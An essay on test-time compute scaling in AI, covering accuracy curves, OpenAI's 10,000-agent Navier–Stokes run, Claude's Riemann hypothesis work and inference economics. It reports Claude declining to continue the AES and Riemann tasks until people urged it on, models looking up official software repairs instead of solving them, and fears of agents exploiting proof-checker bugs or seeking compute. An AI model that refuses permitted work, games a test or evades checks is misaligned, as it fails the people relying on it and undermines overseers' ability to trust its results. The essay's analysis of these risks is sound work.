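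The method used to select an answer can determine whether accuracy rises or falls as the number of attempts grows. Hariri's team collected 80 attempts by a Qwen3 model at each of 120 other competition problems, where a single attempt was right 75.6% of the time. With the same 80 attempts per problem, coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct attempt) was 91.7%, and a vote among the attempts was right 78.3% of the time. Choosing the attempt whose tokens had the highest average log probability, a measure of the model's own confidence, lowered the score to 65.8%.

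We therefore can't infer from R1-32B's plateau at 12,000 tokens how well it would do if someone ran it ten times at that length and checked the results. Longer chains could also still help after voting plateaus, because they might make the right answer the most common one. A fair comparison would have to include the work of scoring the attempts, which Hariri's curves leave out.

### Full marks, missing knowledge and unrecognised answers

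Some curves flatten because scores have nearly reached 100%. On the counting tasks, Opus 4 scored close to that without any reasoning, so more thinking could lower its score but barely raise it. The same model might still benefit from longer thinking on a harder test.

Other curves flatten because the model lacks the facts it needs. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 reasoning models on factual questions without a search tool. For most of them, longer reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting, with almost no change in accuracy. On one test, the share of questions that gpt-oss-20b answered wrongly rose by 25 percentage points with longer reasoning, and 95% of the new errors were on questions it had previously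 declined to answer. In one case, the model proposed a tentative date, then stated it more confidently as it invented supporting details.

Zhao and colleagues also proved a limit, which they write as

*I*(*A*; *R̂*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *p̂*)

Here *A* is the right answer, *R̂* is the answer submitted, *p̂* is the trained model, and *I* measures how much information one thing carries about another. The submitted answer can't contain more information about the fact than the model acquired in training. If a model has learned nothing about a person's birthday, it will be right about one time in 365 however long it thinks, and taking a vote among repeated answers won't help. The limit doesn't matter in mathematics, where the question determines the answer and computation can work it out.

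A search tool removes the limit by letting the model look for the missing facts. On a set of hard research questions, more compute raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% when it could search. Without search, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points.

Longer reasoning can also fail to help when a model doesn't extract the information it needs from a picture. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5's score on a visual test rose only from 2.4% to 10.6% when its cost per question increased almost a hundredfold, and that Claude Fable 5's score did not improve at 31 times the cost.

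Sometimes the system produces a right answer but fails to select it, as happened when the Qwen3 model's attempts were put to a vote. A checker that could see the correct answer picked a right attempt for 89.2% of those problems, 11 percentage points more than the vote did. Hariri's team also ran gpt-oss on 3,600 questions selected from SuperGPQA, a broad test of graduate-level knowledge. On 650 of them, gpt-oss was never right in 80 attempts at high effort, so no checker could have helped.

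### What newer models gain from more effort

Most of the models in these experiments date from 2025, and many are small. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight more recent models on mathematics, science and programming. The models usually solved more tasks at higher effort, but they often failed some that they had solved at a lower setting. On a test of 89 command-line tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 at high effort and 73 at extra high, failing eight that it had solved at high effort and solving five that it had not. This drop could easily be chance, since each task ran only once per setting. When the researchers ran another test four times, such reversals were about as common as random variation would produce.

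On the software repairs that GPT-5.6 Sol completed at every setting, the average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at extra high. Some of the apparent benefit of higher effort came from finding the answers instead of working them out. The test's files included each project's history, and the model looked up the official repair in 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at extra high. At extra high effort, it solved 77.3% of the tasks with the history available and 59.1% after the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access.

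For every model and test, starting at the lowest effort and retrying at the highest only after a failed check did at least as well as always using the highest, and in most cases it cost less. But this method requires a reliable check, and the models could not consistently choose a suitable effort level from the task description alone.

When Gema and colleagues raised the reasoning budget on the same counting questions with irrelevant code, o3 became more accurate and Opus 4 became less accurate. The difference lies in the models, so the experiments above don't support a general limit at 12,000 tokens or any other length.

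Training can also reverse the trend. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes a model that answers questions about sound. Its accuracy collapsed when it reasoned for longer. After training that rewarded the quality of its reasoning as well as its answers, its accuracy rose with the length of its reasoning, to a peak of about 77%.

The point at which accuracy plateaus therefore depends on the model and method. At high effort, 16% of gpt-oss's attempts at the competition problems were unfinished at the limit of 81,920 tokens, five times the largest budget in Zhou's experiment. In the large mathematical runs of 2026, models continued to make progress far beyond the lengths tested here.

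## Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes problem

In September 2026, OpenAI used about 130 billion output tokens on one mathematical problem, roughly 23 times as many as the larger o3 run used on all 100 of its puzzles. The problem is whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which engineers and weather forecasters use to describe moving fluids, can break down. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a group of around 10,000 AI agents solved it in less than four days.

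### What the agents proved

The equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. In suitable units, for an incompressible fluid with velocity *u* and pressure *p*,

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = −∇*p* + *ν*∇²*u* + *f*

The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of the fluid. The right side gives the effects of pressure, viscosity (internal friction, with strength *ν*) and any outside force *f*.

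The agents proved that a three-dimensional fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force, one that has no jumps or kinks and never becomes infinite, can develop a singularity. This means that the fluid's speed grows without bound within a finite time, even though its total energy stays finite.

Without that condition the result would be easy, because one could write down a flow whose speed becomes infinite and then rearrange the equation to find the force that would produce it. Normally that force becomes infinite too. In the agents' solution, a vortex spirals inward and stretches as it speeds up. The other terms in the equation become enormous, but they cancel so precisely that the remaining force stays smooth.

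A proof of any one of four statements settles the official prize problem. In statements A and B, a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth, while in C and D, a fluid under a smooth force can break down. The agents proved C and D, which settles the prize problem but leaves open whether a viscous fluid could break down without an outside force. Scientific American reports that most experts had left the force out of the equations because they assumed it made no difference.

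Setting *ν* to zero gives the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. A smaller group of agents had already proved that solutions to these equations can break down without any outside force.

The work built on a strategy that Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* credits to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who combined infinitely many well-behaved layers of flow into a flow that breaks down. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, but the combined force was rough, and the remaining step was to keep it smooth.

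### From a hundred agents to ten thousand

OpenAI launched the effort on 1 September with an unreleased model, more capable than GPT-6 Astra, that it had been training since 28 August. It assigned agents to every open Millennium problem, including the Riemann hypothesis, and to some easier questions. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. Some groups received the versions of the Navier–Stokes problem that called for a proof, and others received the versions that called for a disproof.

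Nearly 100 agents settled the Euler question in about 50 hours. The researchers then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising of the big problems, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems, and gave them the Euler solution. They used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. They switched to a further-trained version of the model when it became available. The proof came on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a language for machine-checkable proofs, and verify it.

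Dividing 130 billion tokens by 10,000 agents gives about 13 million tokens each. This average is rough, because other groups may have used some of the tokens and more than 10,000 agents may have taken part over the whole run. It is still about 800 times the longest reasoning that Zhou and colleagues tested on R1-32B, whose accuracy had almost stopped rising by 12,000 tokens.

The agents interrupted their reasoning to send 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes, or about one for every 48,000 tokens. An agent probably could not fit 13 million tokens into its context window, so it would have had to carry its findings forward in notes, files or messages. Agents could also learn from one another's mistakes, which is impossible when a system makes independent attempts and compares them only at the end.

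The run does not show how much the extra agents helped. Between the Euler proof and the Navier–Stokes proof, OpenAI changed the problem, the prompts, the number of agents and the model. It has not published a Navier–Stokes run with 100 or 1,000 agents for comparison, so 10,000 may have been far more than the problem needed.

There is better evidence that communication helps. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that shared a directory and had no fixed roles. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, a team of *k* agents succeeded about as often as 4*k* agents working separately, and the advantage grew with the size of the team. The paper also compared teams of four with the best of four separate agents on two research tasks. When packing shapes made of joined squares, the team scored 0.922 and the best separate agent 0.893. When compressing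 a program that recognises handwritten digits, the team got it down to 1,957 bytes and the best separate agent to 3,160.

However, Park and colleagues found that separate agents could do better when compute was limited or when there was no clear measure of progress. Mathematics usually offers such a measure, since agents can check individual steps and prove easier cases first. But 10,000 agents are far more than four, and a group that large could easily duplicate work or spread a mistake.

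### What the run cost

OpenAI has not published an exact cost. Its executives told reporters that solving the problem cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, gave Quanta Magazine an estimate of several million dollars.

The token counts support a figure of that size. In the post *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Willison (2026) calculated that the 300 billion output tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price of $50 per million tokens. At that price, the 130 billion used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million.

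Some secondary sites give much higher cost figures. Latent Space's *OpenAI reports Navier-Stokes singularity find in 88 hours using Astra-next* (2026) puts the cost of the 130 billion tokens at over $40 million in its headline, but gives no calculation. That total would require a price of more than $300 per million output tokens, six times Astra's. A figure of $22 million has also circulated, with no traceable basis.

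The real cost could be well above or below $6.5 million. The internal model may be more expensive to run than Astra, and the calculation leaves out input tokens, the text that the agents read. But a public price includes OpenAI's profit margin.

Anthropic's figures for a smaller project give some idea of the possible range of costs. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports faster attacks on a proposed digital signature scheme and on a weakened version of the AES cipher, which each cost roughly $100,000 at API prices. The AES work produced one billion output tokens, so its total cost was about $100 per million output tokens. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes work would have cost $13 million.

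By the usual rule of thumb for counting operations, generating 130 billion tokens takes about 0.4% of the computation needed to train the same model on 10 trillion tokens, whatever the model's size.

### Cheap solutions and unpublished failures

A month earlier, OpenAI had solved other open problems at far lower cost. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents ten results on questions whose main result had not improved for at least a decade, including how densely spheres can pack in high dimensions. An internal version of Astra found them. OpenAI estimates that the tokens would cost roughly $2,000 at GPT-5.6 Sol prices.

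OpenAI's sentence gives the "total number of tokens needed to find solutions to these problems", which means $2,000 for all ten results, or $200 each on average. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, took it to mean up to $2,000 for each result.

| Work | Output tokens | Approximate cost | Price used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten results, OpenAI | not published | $2,000 in total | GPT-5.6 Sol |
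| Attack on a signature scheme, Anthropic | not published | $100,000 | Anthropic's estimate of API cost |
| Attack on weakened AES, Anthropic | 1 billion | $100,000 | Anthropic's estimate of API cost |
| Navier–Stokes, OpenAI | 130 billion | $6.5 million | GPT-6 Astra, output only |
| All problems in the September run, OpenAI | 300 billion | $15 million | GPT-6 Astra, output only |

The $200 average covers only the cost of finding solutions to problems that the model solved. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, quotes a post in which Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said that the company had also tried other major problems, including Millennium problems, without success. OpenAI did not say how many problems it tried or what the failures cost. If, hypothetically, it had spent $200 on each of 200 problems to get its ten results, each result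 would have cost $4,000.

The September figures give a better idea of how many tokens went to failed attempts. About 170 billion tokens, or $8.5 million at Astra's price, went to problems other than Navier–Stokes. OpenAI reports no solution to any other Millennium problem, though some of those tokens may have gone to the successful Euler run, for which it gives no separate count.

Token costs also don't include the work of checking results. Two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in the AES result, which Claude had found in a week. Checking a mathematical proof is much quicker with Lean, though people must still confirm that the Lean statement matches the original problem.

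### Using more compute than in training

Brown also said that OpenAI had spent little on each of the August problems and could push test-time compute much further. This would help only if models keep improving when given more compute than they had in training, which *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) calls "compute extrapolation".

Without compute extrapolation, a model trained on chains of thought of up to 100,000 tokens does better as its reasoning approaches that length, and then more tokens stop helping. With compute extrapolation, it might keep improving with a million or a billion tokens. Tillman thinks that early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 lacked this ability, and that developers began to master it only in the year before the essay appeared, perhaps only in some subjects.

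To stop a few unusually long training tasks from distorting the comparison, Tillman defines the training limit, *N*, so that 99% of training compute goes to tasks that each use no more than *N*. Two further numbers describe what happens beyond it. The ceiling is the multiple of *N* at which performance stops improving. The slope compares the actual gain beyond *N* with the gain that the earlier curve predicts:

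slope = (actual score at *C* − score at *N*) / (predicted score at *C* − score at *N*)

where *C* is an amount of compute greater than *N*. If a model scores 50% at *N*, and the earlier curve predicts 65% at ten times *N*, an actual score of 59% gives a slope of 0.6. Tillman expects the slope to fall as compute increases, but thinks that many methods will have no absolute ceiling, or one thousands or even a million times above *N*. High ceilings should be easiest to reach in subjects such as mathematics and computer security, where a model can recognise small steps forward.

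The number of agents can also exceed the number used in the model's training. Ethan Knight of OpenAI, quoted by Latent Space, said the company had spent a year using reinforcement learning to train models to collaborate. OpenAI has not disclosed how many agents it used in that training or how much compute each task received, but probably few of the tasks were as large as the Navier–Stokes run. DeepSeek compared 16 answers to each question when training R1-Zero, and 16 runs the size of the Navier–Stokes run would cost over $100 million at Astra's price.

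The run therefore probably went far beyond *N*, which makes it a likely case of compute extrapolation. It isn't a measured case, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the same model would have done on the problem with less compute.

If more compute stops helping at *N*, nobody has a reason to pay for more than that on a single question. Compute extrapolation would remove this limit, so spending would depend on what the buyer can afford. A developer could then spend millions on one question without having trained the model on tasks of that size.

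Test-time compute scaling also makes a model's abilities harder to assess. The UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit on agents' compute changes both their measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks they can solve. A safety test with a small compute budget could therefore miss what the same model can do in a very large run. Rules that limit only training have a similar weakness. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* examines whether extra inference compute could undermine a proposed ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations by making a model more dangerous without further training.

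### A rumour about a rival

OpenAI started the September run after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the rumour concerned Anthropic's models. "We were curious if ours could do it too," he wrote, according to Axios. OpenAI also wanted to test its new model, which had done unusually well on benchmarks.

The rumour was wrong. It came from work by Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic but was collaborating with Buckmaster privately. They had studied fluid equations for about a year using AI models from several companies. By 22 August they had a verified proof that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth force, but that question is not a Millennium problem.

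A rumour like this gives a company a competitive reason to spend money and information about where to spend it. Bae's work on dividing a budget showed that much of the difficulty lies in knowing which questions are hopeless. News that somebody has solved a problem suggests that it is within reach. After OpenAI announced its ten results in August, Alpöge gave the same problems to Claude Fable, without internet access, and had solutions to five of them within a day. Willison suggests that just knowing an unpublished solution exists could now lead people to spend millions of dollars trying to get there first.

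Buckmaster has questioned whether OpenAI learned more than that from the pair's work, much of which they had done using Codex. OpenAI says its researchers and agents did not see the work before its release. It cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's, while Bubeck said the Euler proof used totally different means. If information from the pair's work reached the model, compute alone does not explain the result.

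OpenAI presented the proof as evidence of how quickly its models were improving, and being first helps with that. The $1 million prize cannot explain the spending, because it would have covered only part of the cost and OpenAI says it does not intend to claim it. A race to be first makes parallel scaling especially attractive, because a company that wants an answer within days has to run many agents at once. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours do about as much work as one agent would in a century.

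OpenAI's account doesn't mention the agents asking for more compute or trying to obtain it. OpenAI says it monitored and isolated them throughout. According to Knight, the models decide how to work together, but people decided to move agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes.

In Anthropic's AES project, the researcher had to push Claude to use more compute. Claude ended its first runs by insisting that there was nothing easy to find. When it later tried to switch to a different cipher, the researcher told it to stay with AES and look for something worth publishing.

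## What happened when an AI was asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis

In August 2026, Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, gave an unreleased version of Claude the task from the thought experiment, asking it to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. As in the AES project, the person had to push the model to keep going, and Sumner told it to try again. In a second session, Claude spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which are copies of the model that each work on part of a problem.

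The AI did not prove the hypothesis, but it made a large advance on a related question. Its two sessions used 31 million output tokens, about half as many as the larger o3 run used on a single ARC-AGI-1 puzzle. At the AES project's rate, these tokens would cost about $3,100.

### What the August run proved

The Riemann hypothesis is that all the points where the Riemann zeta function equals zero, apart from a well-understood set, lie on one vertical line in the complex plane, called the critical line. Mathematicians who couldn't prove this tried to show that at least a certain share of the zeros are on the line. Atle Selberg proved in 1942 that the share is greater than zero, and Norman Levinson raised it to a third in 1974. The record had reached 5/12, or about 41.7%, by 2020, and Claude raised it to 67.2%.

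*More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (Claude, 2026) gives the full argument. An earlier version, which reached only one half, is simple enough to outline. Any zeros off the critical line come in pairs, one on each side. Claude built a large matrix that can be calculated from either the zeros or the prime numbers, and looked at how many of its eigenvalues are positive. (An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches space in a particular direction.) Each zero on the line adds at most one positive eigenvalue, and so does each pair off the line, even though it counts as two zeros.

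Suppose a range contains *N* zeros, with *s* on the line and *p* pairs off it. Calculating the matrix from the primes shows that at least three quarters of *N* eigenvalues are positive. Leaving out repeated zeros and small corrections,

*s* + 2*p* = *N* and *s* + *p* ≥ ¾*N*

Subtracting the second from the first gives *p* ≤ ¼*N*, so at least half of the zeros are on the line. The final version also uses the sizes of the eigenvalues, which raises the share to two thirds, and a better choice of matrix adds the final fraction of a percentage point.

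Spending more compute on the same method would have gained very little. For zeros that do not coincide with others, Claude's paper gives a ceiling of about 68.2% for any argument using the same information. Reaching 70% would require facts about the spacing of zeros that mathematicians did not have. The mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that there was no path from these approaches to the hypothesis. Even a result of 100% would not have proved it, because a few exceptions among infinitely many zeros would not lower the percentage.

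### How the subagents divided the work

Anthropic gives a breakdown of the 60 subagents.

| Work | Subagents |
|---|---|
| Developed the key mathematical ideas | 2 |
| Contributed ideas to those two | 13 |
| Tried to develop new ideas and failed | 30 |
| Checked the arguments | 13 |
| Helped write the first draft | 2 |

The attempt used parallel scaling and spent a lot of effort on selection. Half of the subagents found nothing useful, and more than a fifth only did checking. Claude also gave the research subagents a test that took little compute, and most ideas failed quickly. Some functions resemble the zeta function but have zeros off the critical line, so an argument that also "proved" the hypothesis for one of them had to be wrong.

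The transcripts in Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) follow the two subagents that developed the key ideas. The first, E2, started on the evening of 3 August with instructions to bound the number of zeros off the line by counting negative eigenvalues. Within fifty minutes, E2 had concluded that this count was zero wherever it could be calculated, so it gave no useful bound. About an hour and a half later, E2 tried counting the positive eigenvalues instead and got the one-half result.

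The main Claude session, which had launched E2, wrote to Sumner, "I am not telling you half the zeros are on the line," and said its "prior" was that the claim was wrong. It started three reviewers that could not see each other's work and told each to attack a different step, but the argument survived. The next morning Sumner typed "Push it to ⅔", and a second subagent did so in three and a half hours.

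### Who wanted to keep going

In August, Sumner was the one who wanted to continue, whereas in the thought experiment the machine pursues the proof far beyond anything the person wanted. He began the second session by telling Claude to resume work and take "a big leap of faith" in its abilities. Claude replied that the 106 ideas left over from the first session were restatements of known theorems, statements equivalent to the hypothesis, numerical checks that proved nothing, or close to tautologies. "That's not a confidence problem I can fix by believing harder," it wrote. After more urging, it agreed to work at full strength and report honestly what it found. Anthropic says that most of Sumner's later messages were variants of "keep going" or "believe in yourself".

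Claude had considerable freedom over how much compute to use, and it held some back. When Sumner asked for more ideas on the evening of 3 August, Claude proposed seven directions and launched subagents for four of them, including E2. It described the other three as "softer" and offered to start them if Sumner wanted. It was quicker to use compute for checking, and started the three reviewers without waiting for permission. But after ten independent checks of the final argument, Claude wrote that it was "past the point where more of me looking at it adds information". It asked for a human number theorist, and two Anthropic mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, took over.

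This is fairly good evidence that the model did not have a strong drive to use more compute on this task. The evidence is incomplete because Anthropic published full records of only two subagents, and those records leave out the models' private reasoning. Also, no one ran the same task without encouragement, so it is unclear how much Sumner's messages contributed.

Claude's reluctance may not last. Anthropic suggests that Claude was sceptical because its training text describes how hard open problems are and how limited AI is. If so, Claude held back because it underestimated its chances, and a model with a more accurate view might carry on without being urged. Claude was still underestimating its chances in November, when it gave such an effort a 0.05% chance of succeeding within 40 days, according to a forecast reproduced in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz,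 2026).

### Six weeks to a proof

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof also covers the corresponding statement for a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

Mowshowitz dates the start of the work to 6 October, when OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical results. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that one of them showed that no zero in question is more than 3/8 away from the critical line. Alpöge started from another piece of OpenAI's work, a determinant related to an argument by Sergei Stepanov. Stepanov had found a new way to prove an analogue of the hypothesis for curves over finite number systems, using a function that vanishes many times at the same points.

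Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of vanishing many times over. Alpöge worked out a simplified setting where similar ideas applied, and steered the work towards a version for the real problem. Claude then proposed getting the same effect from a long chain of theta lifts, which turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. For a sum over the numbers up to *X*, the chain would have about √*X* links. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The timeline ends on 16 November with a proof of the more general statement.

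Alpöge released the proof as computer code in Lean instead of a conventional paper. The code is 17.4 million lines long, which Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks is probably more Lean than people have ever written. A draft in ordinary mathematical prose was over 250,000 pages long, according to Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*.

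The proof was too long for anyone to read in a day, but computers could check it. On 21 November, the maintainers of Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors, and two separate tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement. Several independently written programs then checked every step.

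These checks also dealt with the possibility that the AI had cheated. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers during 2026. Some people worried that an agent told to prove a theorem might exploit such a bug because that would take far less work than doing the mathematics. Breitner had not seen an agent try this unless asked to, but he had written a checker, con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. The community used it on Alpöge's code.

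### The missing figure for compute

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran many of the tests of the proof on the day it was announced. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that con-leche accepted the whole proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads. Another independent checker took 28 minutes on 80 threads.

The amount of computing power used to find the result is unknown. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that Alpöge had not disclosed how much of Anthropic's computing infrastructure he used, and no figure seems to have appeared by late November. The blog calls computing power central to the result and claims in its title that an ordinary subscription would not have been enough. That may well be right, but it can't be checked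 without the figure. The length of the code doesn't show how much computing power was used, because the code leaves out Claude's reasoning and every failed attempt.

The November proof therefore can't be placed on a scaling curve. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether it took more or less compute than OpenAI used on Navier–Stokes, which was 130 billion tokens. It also isn't clear how much of the improvement since August came from compute, because the November work had an expert in charge, new ideas from OpenAI, six weeks instead of a day and a half, and possibly a better model.

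Still, the proof puts an upper limit on the computing power the task required. Whatever Claude used, a single company could supply it within six weeks while carrying on its other business, so proving the Riemann hypothesis did not take a solar system's worth of computers. It may not even have required AI. The mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo has a separate 940-page draft proof written without AI, though he says it is unfinished and has problems.

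The two cases are much weaker evidence of how a more capable system would behave if it had a harder problem, controlled its own resources and were free to act as it chose. Sumner and Alpöge chose the problem and could stop the work, and Anthropic supplied the computers. Claude also made progress with the resources it had, so neither case shows what it would have done if the only way to make progress had been to take more.

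### A warning about general capability

Many people had expected the hypothesis to remain open for much longer. Just before the announcement, the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was that it would be settled in 2035, down from the 2040s in July. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof. Williams reports that expert forecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026.

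Yudkowsky, whose 2001 catastrophe story centred on the hypothesis, took the proof as a warning. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he calls it the mathematical result that people had most often named in advance as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. He thinks AI's success with famous problems can no longer be explained by those problems happening to suit it, as one could still suspect earlier in 2026. He expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. He compares the situation to a private company having produced a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is not weapons-grade, but the same process might soon enrich it to that level.

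The 2026 warning is about ability, whereas the danger in his story came from designers giving the AI the wrong goal. The warning would apply even if Claude had no interest in acquiring compute, because an AI that could improve other AIs might produce a system that behaves very differently from Claude.

Sutherland made a similar point in 2024, two years before he checked the proof. He said that an AI able to prove the hypothesis was "not one I'd want to meet", and that mathematicians' jobs would then be the least of anyone's problems. Häggström, a mathematician, argues that mathematical ability has much in common with the ability to do AI research, and fears that AI may be able to start improving itself within months.

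One reply is that the hypothesis was easier to prove than people thought. Nate Soares, another writer on AI risk, accepts this but adds that much more efficient AI algorithms may then also be easier to find than people think. Williams raises the stronger objection that the ability may not extend far beyond fields like mathematics and programming, so an AI that could solve the hardest problems in mathematics might still struggle to plan a wedding.

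Much of Yudkowsky's argument depends on how closely AI research resembles mathematics. It is strongest for work that a computer can check quickly and reliably, as con-leche did with 17 million lines of proof. Some AI research is like that, such as making a program run faster. But testing whether a new training method still works in a very large model can take an expensive training run, and testing whether the resulting model is safe is harder still. The proof is also weaker evidence of what Claude can do alone, since Alpöge supplied the analogy that led to it. In August, with only a non-mathematician's encouragement, Claude reached 67.2%.

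## Whether better answers make companies buy more compute

OpenAI spent millions of dollars on the Navier–Stokes problem because it badly wanted the answer. Most customers want inference compute for smaller jobs, such as repairing a program or summarising a contract, where a right answer may be worth only a few dollars. How much to spend on a task depends on the value of a right answer as well as on the scaling curve.

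### The best budget for one task

Suppose a right answer is worth *V* to the buyer, a wrong one is worth nothing, and each unit of compute costs *p*. If accuracy follows the logarithmic formula *a* + *b* ln *C*, then using *C* units on a task gives an expected profit of

*V*(*a* + *b* ln *C*) − *pC*

One more unit of compute adds *Vb*/*C* to the expected value of the answer and *p* to the bill. The gain shrinks as *C* grows and the cost doesn't, so the buyer should stop when they are equal, at

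*C*\* = *Vb*/*p*

Multiplying by the price gives the best amount to spend:

*pC*\* = *Vb*

The price cancels out, so the buyer should spend a fixed fraction *b* of what the answer is worth. If compute becomes ten times cheaper, the buyer uses ten times as much on each task and spends the same amount. Accuracy rises by *b* ln 10, which is 15 percentage points for the invented model in the first section, where *b* is 0.065.

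The constant *a* has also dropped out. A model with a higher *a* gives more right answers at every budget, but companies would have a reason to spend more on each task only if the slope were steeper.

For *N* tasks of similar value, total spending is *NVb*, so it grows if buyers bring more tasks or more valuable ones. Cheaper compute can raise spending indirectly by making new tasks worth attempting. At the best budget, the expected profit on a task is *V* × (accuracy − *b*), so the task is worth attempting only if accuracy is above *b*. Cheaper compute raises the accuracy at that budget. In practice, accuracy has to be further above *b*, because somebody has to check the answers and wrong ones can do damage.

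OpenAI's o3 runs on ARC-AGI-1 show how demanding the formula is. The score rose by 11.8 points when compute rose 172-fold, so

*b* ≈ 0.118 / ln 172 ≈ 0.023

The larger run cost an estimated $4,560 a puzzle. That would be the right amount to spend only if a solution were worth about $200,000, or from $130,000 to $420,000 given the uncertainty in the slope. The smaller run's $26 a puzzle would be right for a solution worth about $1,100.

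ARC Prize paid people roughly $5 a puzzle. The formula gives 11 cents as the amount to spend on a solution worth $5, about a fortieth of the cost of one o3 attempt. OpenAI wanted a higher score rather than the solutions themselves, and a company might reasonably pay an extra $453,000 to show what its next model can do.

### Where the formula fails

The price cancels out only if returns stay logarithmic. The table uses the same invented model, which reaches 80% accuracy with 10 million tokens, and shows how a tenfold fall in price affects spending in three cases.

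| Case | Spending per question at $10 per million tokens | Spending per question at $1 per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic returns throughout, right answer worth $1,000 | $65 | $65 |
| Accuracy stops rising at 80%, right answer worth $10,000 | $100 | $10 |
| System useless below 80% accuracy, worth $50 a question above it | $0 | $10 |

Once a buyer's answers are so good that improving them would add no value, the buyer saves the full amount of any price cut instead of buying more compute. If a task requires a minimum quality, nobody buys until the price of reaching it falls far enough, and then everybody with a suitable task does. This may be true of companies that want an AI to handle refunds without supervision, since a system that gets half of them wrong is useless to them.

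A mathematical proof is worth little until it is correct, when it gains its full value, *V*. Suppose each attempt at a problem costs *c* and succeeds with probability *q*. Another attempt is worthwhile whenever *qV* is greater than *c*, however many have already failed. If it is, a buyer who knows *q* and can check the answers should continue until an attempt works. This costs *c*/*q* on average, which could be almost as much as *V*. Nobody knows *q* for an open problem, so each failure is a reason to lower the estimate, and the buyer gives up when it gets too low.

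Competition can also raise spending. Suppose two companies compete for a prize worth *V*, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their combined spending. If both choose optimally, each spends a quarter of *V*. With ten companies, each spends 9% of *V*, for a total of 90%. A company working alone with o3's slope would spend 2.3%. This kind of rivalry explains OpenAI's September run, which began with a rumour about Anthropic, better than the single-buyer formula does.

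A subscriber on a flat monthly fee pays nothing extra for a longer answer, so what they spend doesn't depend on how much they value it. Under logarithmic returns, more compute always helps a little, so the subscriber has no reason to stop before the provider's limit. The provider therefore has to decide how much compute the fee should cover.

### How fast demand and supply are growing

Under the formula, total spending can grow quickly only if tasks become more numerous or more valuable. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) is the best public attempt to compare the world's demand for tokens with its capacity to produce them.

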